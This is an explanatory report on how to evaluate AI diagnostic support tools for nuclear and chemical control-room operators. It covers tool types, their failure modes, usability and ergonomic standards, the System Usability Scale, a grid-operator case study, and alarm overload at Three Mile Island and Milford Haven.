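# Evaluating AI Diagnostic Support for Control-Room Operators: Usability, Information Load and Calibrated Trust

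## Control-room work and the AI tools that help with diagnosis

When something goes wrong in a nuclear power station or a chemical plant, control-room operators have to work out the cause from alarms and instrument readings, often within minutes. A diagnostic support tool is software that helps them by using the plant's readings to identify a probable cause, a ranked list of possible causes, or the written procedure that fits. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, already discussed computers that would advise operators from stored decision tables. Newer tools use machine learning and, in the past few years, large language models.

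### The crew and its work

Operators use screens and remote controls to monitor and run a plant from its control room. Automatic controllers do most of the steady regulation, so an operator normally watches and steps in when a reading drifts or an alarm sounds. *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators’ performance in process industries* describes a typical screen, from a simulator of a small chemical process. When something goes wrong, a beep sounds and the name of the affected variable turns from black to red. A panel shows how each variable has changed over time, and the operator uses sliders to open and close the valves. The operator has two minutes to deal with a disturbance before the process shuts down automatically.

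The size and roles of a control-room crew vary with the plant. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a dairy where one operator and a shift supervisor run the control room around the clock in twelve-hour shifts, and one of them sometimes has to leave the room. A nuclear crew is larger, typically with separate operators for the reactor and the turbine side under a supervisor. Field operators work in the plant, next to the equipment.

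*Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of operators in a simulated chemical control room, includes a disturbance that shows what the job involves. A pump draws methanol from a storage tank into the plant. Nitrogen fills the space above the liquid, and an automatic controller adjusts the nitrogen inflow to hold the pressure steady. When the controller fails, the operator has to regulate the nitrogen by hand. Then the nitrogen stops flowing while the pump keeps drawing methanol, and the pressure falls.

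Pressure can fall for more than one reason, and the right response depends on the cause. If only the controller has failed, adjusting the nitrogen by hand is enough. If the main nitrogen supply has failed (another scenario in the same study), the operator must switch to a slow-starting backup and slow the pump to gain time. If the pressure gauge is wrong, the tank may need no intervention at all. The screen does not directly show which of these has happened. *Suppressing Spurious Causal Chains in Alarm-Triggered Alarm Phenomena* notes that sensors often cannot measure the underlying fault; they measure its effects, and alarms go off when those effects cross a threshold.

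Operators also cannot fix some disturbances from the control room. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) uses the same kind of tank failure and a harder case, in which a temperature controller fails and the reactor may overheat. The operator first adjusts the cooling water by hand. The supervisor then advises that the repair needs a field operator, and the control-room operator controls the reactor's temperature while the field operator works on site. This case also includes an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them.

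Nuclear plant crews respond to alarms by following written procedures, on paper or on screen. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes how alarms alert the crew, which then assesses the state of the plant and decides whether to enter an abnormal operating procedure, the written instructions for one particular disturbance. Large pressurised water reactors have many such procedures, with overlapping symptoms. If the crew picks the wrong one, or picks the right one late, an abnormal situation can grow into an emergency.

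### The decision ladder

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Danish research centre Risø, gave the best-known description of this path in *The human data processor as a system component* (1974). He used accident records and what operators said aloud while starting up a power plant to work out which steps a novice would have to take between the first cue and the final movement of a valve. He drew those steps as a ladder.

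On the way up the decision ladder, an alarm alerts the operator, who observes the instrument readings, identifies the plant state behind them, and interprets what that state means for safety and production. At the top, the operator chooses a goal. On the way down, the operator determines the target state, the task that will reach it and the procedure to follow, then acts. On the methanol tank, the low-pressure alarm is the alert, checking the nitrogen flow is observation, and concluding that the supply has failed is identification. The goal is to keep the pressure up even if production slows, and the way down consists of switching to the backup and slowing the pump.

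Experienced operators rarely work through every step of the decision ladder. They recognise a pattern and go straight from an observation to a familiar task. Rasmussen found that highly practised operators hardly read their instruments and instead used the control panel to answer yes-or-no questions about what they already suspected. This is fast, but it leaves them poorly prepared for a disturbance that only resembles a familiar one.

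He also distinguished two tasks that people tend to group together as "diagnosis". While the plant is in danger, the operator needs to know which balance is upset. If a reactor produces more heat than the cooling removes, for example, cutting power restores the balance whatever the cause. Finding the broken component can wait until the plant is stable. A tool that is very good at naming a failed part may therefore give the crew information they do not yet need.

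Diagnosis sits in the middle of the ladder. Instruments and alarms handle much of the detecting, and designers can plan responses in advance and write them down as procedures. But Rasmussen and Goodstein explain that symptoms vary too much from one event to the next for designers to do the same with diagnosis, so they usually leave it to the crew. Rasmussen and Goodstein were also sceptical of storing advice in advance, warning that it risks being trivial in frequent situations and wrong in rare ones, and that operators would lose confidence in it. They preferred computers that check readings against physical laws as events unfold and show operators the results, leaving the crew to choose priorities.

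Cho and Lee take up the ladder for an AI tool. A display that only shows a final answer, they argue, skips the rungs where operators need help: identifying the state, drawing up candidate explanations and weighing them. Their design shows the most likely abnormal state and its procedure number in a yellow panel. Selecting it opens a list of candidates with confidence levels. Other panels show

- the time left before the reactor trips (shuts down automatically),
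- which plant systems contributed most to the diagnosis, coloured by weight,
- whether the plant meets the entry conditions of the procedure, and whether any sensor looks faulty.

The design is based on an analysis of how operators think. Cho and Lee have not yet connected the module to a plant simulator or tested it with operators.

### Kinds of tool

To build a classifier, engineers run a plant simulator through each fault on a fixed list many times and fit a statistical model to the labelled recordings. Given new readings, the model scores every fault on the list. The fault with the highest score becomes the diagnosis, and the others can be shown in a ranked list. Cho and Lee note that studies of nuclear plants generally report high accuracy for such models on predefined sets of events.

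**Probabilistic models of causes.** Here engineers write down the possible causes, how common each one is, and how likely each is to produce a given reading. Bayes' rule then turns readings into probabilities:

P(cause | readings) ∝ P(readings | cause) × P(cause)

In the tank example, suppose a failed controller is three times as common as a lost nitrogen supply, so their starting probabilities are 75% and 25% (all numbers here are invented). The gauge on the supply line then reads low, which happens in 90% of supply losses and, because gauges sometimes err, in 5% of controller failures. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching rate gives 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225 for the supply and 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375 for the controller. Rescaled to add up to one, these give a probability of about 86% that the supply was lost. The operator can see which reading changed the ranking, which is harder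 with most classifiers.

PRO-AID, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, is the clearest example of a physics-based fault finder. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) joins it to a language model. PRO-AID uses equations that a healthy plant must satisfy. In a heat exchanger, for instance, the heat lost by the hot stream must match the heat gained by the cold stream. The difference between the two sides of an equation, called the residual, should be zero apart from noise. Each residual depends on a known set of sensors and components, so a given fault disturbs some residuals and not others, and this pattern is the fault's signature.

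The team tested this on a liquid sodium loop at Argonne by adding a false 10 °C to the signal from one temperature sensor at a heat exchanger's outlet. About a minute later, once the deviation was statistically distinguishable from noise, five residuals had become active in a pattern that matched a fault in that sensor. The language model, GPT-4, had a supporting role. A separate program, the symbolic engine, gave it the links between residuals, faults and sensors, and GPT-4 put the diagnosis into words and answered questions such as why the other faults had been ruled out. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) similarly pairs a language model with a map of a plant's functions, for a nuclear plant's auxiliary feedwater system.

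**General language-model assistants.** A language model can also make the diagnosis itself from the evidence, with or without a specialist tool's output. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant often used as a test case in research. Seven current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each sorted 150 simulated runs into six classes. They averaged 64.67% accuracy on their own and 77.43% when they were also given the answer of a simple classifier, which scored 83.33% alone.

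The losses came mostly from models failing to adopt the classifier's correct answer. In 295 cases a model had been wrong by itself and the classifier was right, and in 140 of them the model's final answer was still wrong. Models gave up a right answer for the classifier's wrong one in 15 of 99 cases. Kim is an independent researcher and the paper is a preprint. He also picked a classifier that made enough mistakes to be worth correcting, so the 83% figure does not show how well the best classifiers can do. The gap between the combination and the classifier is also uncertain (5.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.0). Still, the result is a reason to doubt that adding a fluent assistant to a good diagnostic tool improves the diagnosis.

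### How the tools fail

A classifier can choose only among the faults on its list. If the real fault is not there, it still scores the ones that are, and one of those scores may be high. Cho and Lee count unpredictable behaviour outside the training data among the main barriers to using AI diagnosis in nuclear plants. A causal model has the same problem when its designers have left out a cause. Rasmussen and Goodstein's old objection to decision tables, that stored advice is limited to what its designers foresaw, also applies to a classifier's training runs. Checking readings against physical laws avoids part of this problem, since a heat balance that does not add up shows that something is wrong even when no fault signature matches.

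Faulty sensors are another weakness. In a common case from the dairy study, a sensor on a milk container wrongly signals that the container is empty, and the operator, following the alert, starts the cleaning cycle with milk still inside. The mistake usually goes unnoticed for about five minutes, until green product mixed with detergent comes out of the cheese line. An AI tool fed by the same sensor would start from the same false reading. PRO-AID explicitly looks for sensor faults, but it needs enough other sensors to check each one against.

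Simulators also differ from plants, where pumps wear and instruments drift, so a model trained on clean simulated data can lose accuracy on real readings. Accuracy figures from a simulator are therefore best treated as upper estimates until someone repeats the test on plant data.

Language models can also invent answers. An Argonne press release, quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, says that the symbolic engine "acts to eliminate hallucinations". A test of one sensor fault on one test loop cannot show that, and the published output gives some reason for caution. When asked about a healthy sensor, GPT-4 described its readings as increasingly inconsistent, then correctly concluded that it was working normally. An operator would have a hard time using that explanation. Bye (2026), writing from the Halden human-factors project in Norway,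 says in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. He adds that conventional machine-learning models can at least be validated to give the same output for the same input. Kim had to run every case twice because the language models could give different answers to the same prompt.

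### What plants use in late 2026

Most of the 94 nuclear reactors in the United States have adopted AI tools this year, mainly to search records, prepare regulatory paperwork and find out how a plant solved a problem before, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of an IEEE Spectrum report. Atomic Canyon (2026), a Californian company, announced in August that its assistant NIVA was available across the North American fleet. NIVA answers questions from industry documents and searches reports of past events. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) lists a troubleshooting assistant as still in development, with a pilot planned for later this year. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time.

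Bye explains the pattern by who uses the output and when. An engineer searching old reports has time to check the results, but an operator in the control loop often does not. The operator's decisions change the state of the plant in real time, so safety requirements are strict. Tools that advise operators on a diagnosis during a disturbance are mostly still at the research stage. PRO-AID has been run on a test loop, and Cho and Lee's display has not yet been tried with operators.

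The exceptions are close to control-room tools but don't quite fill the gap. Nuclearn (2026), another American supplier, says that its Equipment AI diagnoses alarms in real time from sensor data and plant records and is live at several nuclear plants. This is the vendor's own account, and the product it describes is more for engineers than for the crew on shift. Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* mentions ThermalLimits.ai, which forecasts how close the fuel in boiling water reactors will come to its thermal limits. Its makers developed it with two US utilities.

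Some chemical plants have let algorithms act as well as advise. *Shadow operator* (2023) reports on an air separation plant where an algorithm changed the production load automatically. It worked well most of the time, but once it made a wrong decision that caused a serious nitrogen blockage. Nobody switched the algorithm off until an alarm sounded, and the operator's slow manual recovery then made things worse. *Assessment of Situation Awareness Conflict Risk between Human and AI* describes operators in process plants using machine learning to narrow the search for a root cause. In the wider power industry, POWER's *Fewer People, Older Assets, Higher Stakes* quotes Ahmed Wafi of Schneider Electric, who wants AI to start by making recommendations that people check, then take over control one loop at a time.

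### What a test has to measure

Most of the figures so far describe tools on their own, not crews using them. Kim's experiment shows how easily a study can overstate how well a crew performs with a tool. If he had compared the language models only with their own unaided scores, he would have reported a gain of 12.8 points and missed that the classifier did better on its own. A trial with operators needs to compare the crew using the tool with both the crew alone and the tool alone, and it needs to include runs in which the tool is wrong.

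A score for correct diagnoses leaves a lot out. The crew may get the answer right but take too long to find it on the screen, or focus so closely on the tool that it misses the next alarm. After months of following good advice, it may also lose the ability to notice bad advice. The main question is therefore what to measure, in which people and under what conditions, to show whether a diagnostic tool helps a crew run its plant.

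## Usability and ergonomic fit

A full simulator trial with licensed crews is expensive, and a diagnostic tool can fail one because of basic design faults. The text may be too small, or the advice may open over the trend the operator was watching. Cheaper tests can catch many of these faults first by checking whether operators can do their job with the tool and whether it fits the control room.

### What usability means

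ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), part 11 of ISO 9241, gives the usual definition of usability: the extent to which particular users can use a product to reach particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular setting. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they reach the goals. Efficiency is how much time, effort or money they use relative to the result. Satisfaction is how well their physical, mental and emotional responses to using the product match their needs and expectations.

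In the methanol tank example, a diagnostic tool is effective if the operator correctly concludes that the nitrogen supply has failed. It is efficient if reaching that conclusion takes forty seconds and two screens instead of two minutes and nine screens. If operators say after the simulator session that they liked the tool, that is evidence of satisfaction but not of effectiveness or efficiency.

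ISO also treats usability as an outcome of use, not a property of the product. The same display might work well for an engineer on a quiet day shift and badly for an operator ten hours into a night shift with alarms coming in. A usability score therefore means little without a description of who used the tool, for what task and in what setting.

The choice of goal matters even more for a tool that gives advice. If the goal in a test is to open the tool and read out its top diagnosis, a tool with the wrong diagnosis can still get full marks. If the goal is to find out what is wrong with the plant, the wrong diagnosis counts against the tool. The first kind of goal is much easier to score, so it is worth checking which kind a study used before reading its results.

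### Fit with the room and the other displays

Ergonomic fit is how well a tool's display suits the operator's eyes, ears and reach, the room, and the other displays in use. It depends on where the display sits and how far away it is, what its colours and sounds already mean in that control room, how many steps it takes to open or dismiss the advice, and whether it uses the same equipment names as the rest of the plant.

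The position of information matters more on screens than it did on hardwired panels. On a panel, every gauge and switch has a fixed place and the operator can scan them all. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, notes that computer displays show only a portion of the information at a time, and compares this to looking into a room through a keyhole. A diagnostic tool takes up some of that limited space. If its window covers the pressure trend, the operator cannot read the advice and see the evidence for it at the same time.

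The NRC's staff review control-room designs against a catalogue of guidelines, NUREG-0700. Its fourth revision, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), came out in January and adds a section on how the displays and controls in a room work together. The international counterpart for the room itself is ISO 11064. Part 4, *Ergonomic design of control centres* (ISO, 2013), covers the layout and dimensions of workstations, mainly for people seated at screens. The British edition, *Ergonomic design of control centres Layout and dimensions of workstations* (BSI, 2013), contains an annex on arranging displays and a matrix for recording whether a design conforms. NUREG-0700 overlaps with ISO 11064 because the NRC drew on the standard for its sections on workstations, room layout and surroundings.

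Many of the rules are specific enough to check with a ruler. NUREG-0700 sets a minimum letter size as an angle, because what matters is how large a letter looks from the operator's position. The minimum is 16 minutes of arc, a minute being a sixtieth of a degree. Kovesdi and Joe (2017), in *A Review of Human-System Interface Design Issues*, give the conversion:

H = 6.283 × D × MA / 21,600

H is the height of the letter, D the viewing distance in the same unit, and MA the angle in minutes of arc. An operator sitting 70 cm from the screen needs letters at least 3.3 mm high, and a supervisor reading it from four metres away needs letters about 19 mm high. A diagnosis panel with letters sized for the operator is therefore unreadable to the supervisor, who may be the one choosing the procedure.

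Other rules from the same catalogue, as Kovesdi and Joe and the NRC give them, include:

- The contrast between text and background is at least 3:1, and preferably above 7:1.
- Touch buttons measure at least 0.6 inches (15 mm) each way, with gaps of at least 0.1 inches.
- In normal conditions, highlighting takes up no more than 10% of a display.
- Each colour stands for one kind of information, and a red-green difference always comes with a second cue, such as a label.
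- A support tool uses the same names, abbreviations, symbols and colour codes as the main displays.
- Messages from automation do not interrupt the operator unless they are urgent, and operators can consult the tool without cancelling what they are doing.
- Announcements over loudspeakers do not drown out alarms.

The last rule is about the plant's public-address system, but a diagnostic tool that talks or chimes raises the same problem.

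These rules can catch mistakes in a design that looks sensible on its own. For example, the yellow diagnosis panel in Cho and Lee's module breaks the rule about colours if the control room already uses yellow for medium-priority alarms. An operator glancing across the room could then mistake a suggestion for an alarm.

The 2020 edition of NUREG-0700 has nine guidelines written specifically for support tools, and the NRC traces all nine to a 1994 report. Under one of them, the tool should be able to list each rule it applied and match it to an event. This suits an expert system built from if-then rules, but a trained classifier has no such rules to list. O'Hara and colleagues name no substantive change to the support-tool section in the 2026 revision, so reviewers will have to decide for themselves what an AI tool should show instead.

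### Early and cheap methods

The cheapest method is a guideline review, in which one or two reviewers check images of the proposed screens and mark each guideline as met or not met. The review needs no simulator or operators, so a team can do it while changes are still inexpensive.

Kovesdi and Joe summarise three such reviews, which Idaho National Laboratory carried out for US utilities that were replacing old control-room equipment, including turbine controls. Across the three reviews, the designs failed to meet 38 of the 135 guidelines applied. Thirty-five of these concerned how the screens presented information. Kovesdi and Joe rated five of the 38 as high priority: text too small to read, numbers in a form the operator could not use directly, no trend display for certain safety readings, touch buttons too small or too close together, and weak contrast. They did not base the ratings on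 a formal risk assessment.

Buttons can easily end up smaller than intended. If a plant installs a display designed for a 22-inch screen on a 19-inch one, a button that was exactly 0.6 inches wide shrinks to about 0.52 inches. On a turbine speed control, that raises the chance that an operator presses the wrong button. A new diagnostic tool is likely to have the same problem, because it has to fit wherever the existing displays leave space.

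The designs met all 16 guidelines on navigation and interaction, but this is limited evidence of usability because the reviewers assessed still images. Reviewers can tell from still images whether the text is large enough, but not whether an operator would find the right page under time pressure or whether the advice would arrive soon enough to be useful.

The next step up is an expert walk-through, in which evaluators write down a task and the correct sequence of actions. For each action, they ask whether an operator would know what to do next, notice the control, connect it with the goal and understand the screen's response. For Cho and Lee's display, the sequence might be to notice the yellow panel, select it, compare the candidate faults, check the entry conditions and open the procedure. If nothing on the panel suggests that it opens a list, the evaluators would find the problem at the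 second action.

The weakness of a walk-through is that it starts from a correct path chosen by the evaluators. For a diagnostic tool, they will naturally choose the path on which the tool is right. An operator who doubts the diagnosis leaves the tool and goes back through the raw readings, so the evaluators need to walk through that path as well.

Experts also struggle to imagine what they don't know, so evaluators ask operators to think aloud. The operator works through a scenario and says what they are looking at, what they expect and what puzzles them, while an evaluator silently takes notes. Rasmussen built his decision ladder partly from recordings of operators thinking aloud. The method is good at revealing misunderstandings that a log of mouse clicks would miss. For example, an operator might read "87%" beside a fault as the chance that the plant will trip.

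Thinking aloud, however, slows operators down and competes with the talk the crew needs to coordinate, so times from think-aloud sessions are unsuitable as a measure of speed. Evaluators commonly avoid this by recording the scenario while the operator works without thinking aloud, then playing it back and asking the operator to comment. Operators forget some details by then, and they sometimes make their reasoning sound neater than it was.

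Interviews after the scenarios reveal problems that the scenarios missed. Operators know which readings they compare during a start-up and which abbreviations nobody on shift uses. In the Idaho reviews, operator feedback revealed the missing trend display, one of the five high-priority faults. Kovesdi and Joe also found tables sorted alphabetically when operators needed them sorted by importance, which only operators can judge.

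Questionnaires turn opinions into numbers that a team can compare between versions of the tool. Some measure workload and others measure trust, and both kinds have their own difficulties. The most widely used usability questionnaire has ten statements.

### The System Usability Scale

The *System Usability Scale (SUS)* asks people to rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the scoring has to turn half of them round. An answer x to an odd statement earns x − 1 points, and an answer x to an even statement earns 5 − x. Each statement is then worth 0 to 4 points, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100:

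SUS = 2.5 × [sum over odd statements of (x − 1) + sum over even statements of (5 − x)]

Here is an invented set of answers from one operator who has just tried a diagnostic tool.

| Statement (shortened) | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it frequently | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is unnecessarily complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need a technical person's help | 2 | 3 |
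| 5. Its functions are well integrated | 2 | 1 |
| 6. It has too much inconsistency | 3 | 2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It is awkward to use | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot before I could start | 2 | 3 |

The points add up to 28, and multiplying by 2.5 gives a score of 70, which is not a percentage. The average for everyday software is usually put at about 68, so this operator finds the tool about as usable as an ordinary program.

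The single score also hides the most useful answer in the table, the 2 for integration. Another operator could reach 70 by finding the tool well integrated but hard to learn, a problem that needs a different fix. The first statement also fits badly, since nobody wants to use a tool for plant disturbances frequently. None of the ten statements covers whether the operator got the diagnosis right. The scale measures satisfaction and some impressions of how hard the tool was to use, and a team has to measure effectiveness and speed separately.

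### The GridOptions study

The best example of these methods applied to an AI tool in a working control room comes from the power grid. A grid is congested when a line would have to carry more power than it safely can, and an overloaded line can set off a chain of failures. The GridOptions tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several plans for relieving congestion, mostly by changing how lines connect at substations, with evidence for and against each plan. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) reports that operators keep full control over which plan to use and carry it out themselves.

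In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with all eight of its users, all senior operators. Each operator came to the control room alone, filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance, and did a walk-through of 11 sub-tasks. The evaluators recorded whether the operator completed each sub-task alone, completed it with help, or failed. The walk-through therefore tested what operators did rather than what experts expected them to do.

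Nobody failed a sub-task. Four operators completed everything without help, two had a question only about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often. The overall task success score was 90 out of 100.

In a second round, Viebahn and colleagues recorded three of the eight participants doing a few broader tasks. The three then filled in the SUS and a workload questionnaire. The team chose two who had done very well in the walk-through, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results, and one who had done less well. The average SUS score was 91.7. The average workload score was 0.0, which suggests that the tasks were too easy to test workload.

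The recordings show in unusual detail what operators must do to reach the tool's advice. Viebahn and colleagues divided the work into 20 steps. Six are physical actions, such as opening a table, and the rest are things to look at or decide. The operator chooses the data, looks at what will happen if nobody intervenes, finds the overloaded lines, and brings up the tool's plans only at step 12. All three operators followed the designers' intended route, except that they sometimes skipped the last two steps, which involve the substation drawing, because they already knew which switches to operate.

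That order has an advantage in day-ahead planning because operators study the problem before they see any suggestions. Twelve steps might be too many in a nuclear control room with a few minutes before a reactor trip. The figures for GridOptions therefore support its use in day-ahead planning but provide little evidence about urgent diagnosis.

The published spread of 0.5 around the 91.7 average is impossible for three people on the 0-to-100 scale, where individual scores move in steps of 2.5. Totals of 36, 37 and 37 out of 40 have a spread of 0.5 and average 91.7 once multiplied by 2.5, so the three scores were almost certainly 90, 92.5 and 92.5. Each operator lost only three or four of the 40 points, including one or two on the statement that the functions are well integrated, which they rated 3 or 4 out of 5.

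The near-perfect average included a lower mark on the statement closest to ergonomic fit, which agrees with what others report. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* notes that operators still have to combine GridOptions with several other decision aids in the control room. NESO, which runs the grid in Great Britain, compared similar software and found that the user interfaces were underdeveloped for control rooms and that the software was not integrated with the systems operators already use.

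Usability tests with few users are likely to find common design faults but miss rare ones. If a fault affects a share p of operators, the chance that at least one of n test users encounters it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault that affects one operator in four, that chance is 58% with three users and 90% with eight. For one that affects one in twenty, it is 14% with three and 34% with eight.

The walk-through included all eight operators who used the tool, so it settles whether current users can work it, but not whether new recruits, operators at another company, or the same eight on a bad day could. It did not compare planning with and without the tool, so the scores cannot show that operators made better decisions with it. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge the most serious gap, which is that the AI did not offer a poor plan in any scenario. They also suggest that a more stressful situation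 could have given different results. Two of the five researchers work for TenneT, a grid operator, which is a reason to want a repeat by outsiders, though it does not make the results wrong.

### When operators prefer the old panel

Usability results are easy to interpret when all the scores are good, as in the GridOptions study. But performance and preference can conflict. For example, crews testing a digital replacement for an analog turbine panel in a simulator might bring the turbine up to speed, raise the load and handle a turbine trip without a mistake, then say they would rather keep the old panel. By ISO's definition of usability, the new panel is effective but its users are dissatisfied.

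Familiarity is one explanation. An operator with twenty years on the old panel reaches for the right switch without looking, but cannot do this on the new screen. Familiarity also affects satisfaction as ISO defines it, because satisfaction depends on whether the system meets the user's expectations, and operators' expectations come largely from the equipment they already know.

But the operators may also have noticed a real loss. The NRC describes how an operator using software controls may have to watch the mouse, an icon and a separate window showing the result, all for one action. The old dial combined the control and its reading. However, Kovesdi and Joe point out that analog gauges stick, indicator bulbs burn out, spare parts are getting scarce, and operators have to combine scattered readings in their heads. Simply asking operators which they prefer cannot show whether a complaint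 is well founded or comes from habit.

To tell whether an operator's preference comes from habit or from missing information, a team can ask for reasons specific enough to check. If an operator says "I can't see the speed and the valve position together," the team can count how often operators switch screens to compare the two. The team can also repeat the test after several weeks of practice, which should weaken a preference that comes from habit but not one that comes from missing information.

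The claim that the crews "made no mistakes" also needs scrutiny, because after ten runs without an error the true error rate could still be as high as about 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Easy scenarios also hide differences between panels, since nobody fails on either one. Adding a failed gauge or a second disturbance to the turbine trip could reveal a difference.

With AI diagnosis, the greater worry is that operators may like a tool that does not help them. A language model's explanation reads smoothly, which should raise its ease-of-use score whether or not the diagnosis is right. An operator reading the answers of Kim's language models could not have known that the simple classifier behind them did better on its own. A team that collects ratings should therefore also record, in the same runs, whether each operator reached the right diagnosis and how long it took.

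## Information load

Information load is how much an operator must find, read and integrate to do a task, given the time available. Forty readings are a heavier load for someone who has two minutes to work out from them which pump has failed than for someone copying them into a log. An operator can therefore rate a display highly after a calm session and still be unable to keep up with it during a plant upset. Questionnaires such as NASA-TLX measure how hard the work feels, which is separate from information load.

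Operators who say they were overloaded may mean any of three things. They may have received so many signals that they missed the one that mattered. They may have had too little time to read and combine even a modest number of signals. Or the signals may not have shown what mattered, in which case fewer signals or more time would not have helped.

An operator monitoring the methanol tank can face too many alarms, too little time or missing information. A lost nitrogen supply might set off twenty alarms in the units downstream, or the pressure might reach its limit in forty seconds. Even with a single alarm and half an hour to diagnose it, an operator whose screen has no gauge for the supply line cannot tell a failed controller from a lost supply. Filtering alarms would help with the twenty alarms but would not provide the missing reading.

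David Woods, who studies how people manage complex systems, and his colleagues divided data overload in much the same way, into clutter, a workload bottleneck, and the difficulty of finding what is significant. They thought the last problem was the hardest because what a reading means depends on what else is happening in the plant.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, shut down automatically after its water supply failed. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

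The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light on the panel had misled the operators. The light showed only that the control system had signaled a valve to close, not whether the valve had closed. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut and "did not heed other indications". Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators worried that the cooling system was filling up completely and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

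More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. Even before the accident, a shift supervisor told the President's Commission, there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the panel, recalled wanting to throw the alarm panel away because it gave them no useful information, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind and jammed at one point, so the crew could not use it to work out which alarm had come first.

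Lack of time explains less, because although the first minutes were frantic, the leak went on for over two hours, long enough to check a valve again. In September 1977, the crew at Davis-Besse, a plant from the same supplier, had shut off a similar leak after about 20 minutes.

The President's Commission pointed out that the operators could see the pressure and temperature of the coolant, but nothing showed directly that the combination meant the water was turning to steam. Water at 290 °C stays liquid at 150 bar and boils at 70 bar. An operator who knew that still had to find both readings, remember the boiling curve and compare the readings with it, all while believing that the valve was shut. A meter showing the margin to boiling gives the result of that comparison at a glance, and US plants installed such meters after the accident.

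Silencing ninety of the hundred alarms would not have changed the valve light. Besides faulting the panel, the Commission found the training greatly deficient and the procedures confusing, and a better-trained crew might have doubted the light. But it agreed that a few fairly inexpensive improvements to the control room would have made the accident significantly easier to manage.

### Milford Haven

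On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators shut down most of the plant but kept the catalytic cracker running. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, the British safety regulator, describes what followed. An outlet valve on a process vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into the vessel. Once it was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system to the flare, which could not cope with it. A pipe failed, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the cloud exploded some five hours after the trouble started.

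In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, one every 2.3 seconds. No one can read an alarm, decide what it means and respond at that rate. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* recounts that most of the system's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, although many were only informative, so the priorities gave little guidance.

The operators had hours in which they could have prevented the explosion by shutting the unit down or simply stopping the flow into the vessel. HSE lists the attempts to keep the unit running among the failures. But to see the need to stop, the operators had to notice that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, and the screens gave no overview of the process. HSE's investigators recommended displays that include a summary of mass and volume balances. Comparing these balances is the kind of check that Rasmussen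 and Goodstein wanted computers to do, and it would have worked here even though the valve reading was false.

In both accidents, a valve's indication was wrong, and the alarms peaked after the operators had already misread the plant. Fewer alarms at Milford Haven would have given the operators more time to think in the last ten minutes, but an overview of the flows might have stopped the sequence hours earlier.

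### What alarm management learned

Engineers already had names for most problems with alarm systems. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, list avalanches of alarms during an upset, standing alarms that stay lit for weeks, nuisance alarms, alarms that only report a status, and "alarm inflation", the steady growth in the number of alarms. They cite an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute in a major incident at a nuclear station.

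The standard remedy starts by defining an alarm. Guidance from the IChemE Safety Centre, a process-safety body run by Britain's chemical engineers, uses the definition in the industry standards, which is that an alarm indicates a problem that requires an operator to act. In rationalisation, a team reviews each alarm and asks what the operator should do, what happens if the operator does nothing, and how long there is to respond. If the operator has nothing to do, the team removes the alarm or turns it into a log entry.

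In the methanol tank example, low pressure in the nitrogen supply passes the test because the operator must switch to the backup and slow the pump within minutes. A message that the backup valve has opened fails it because the operator has just opened that valve.

The team then gives each remaining alarm a priority, usually based on how severe the consequence is and how little time there is to respond. A common target is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high priority. With that split, about 100 of the 2,040 alarms at Milford Haven would have been high priority. Researchers in Italy have compared prioritised and unprioritised alarms on a simulated formaldehyde plant, in an experiment that also included an AI tool.

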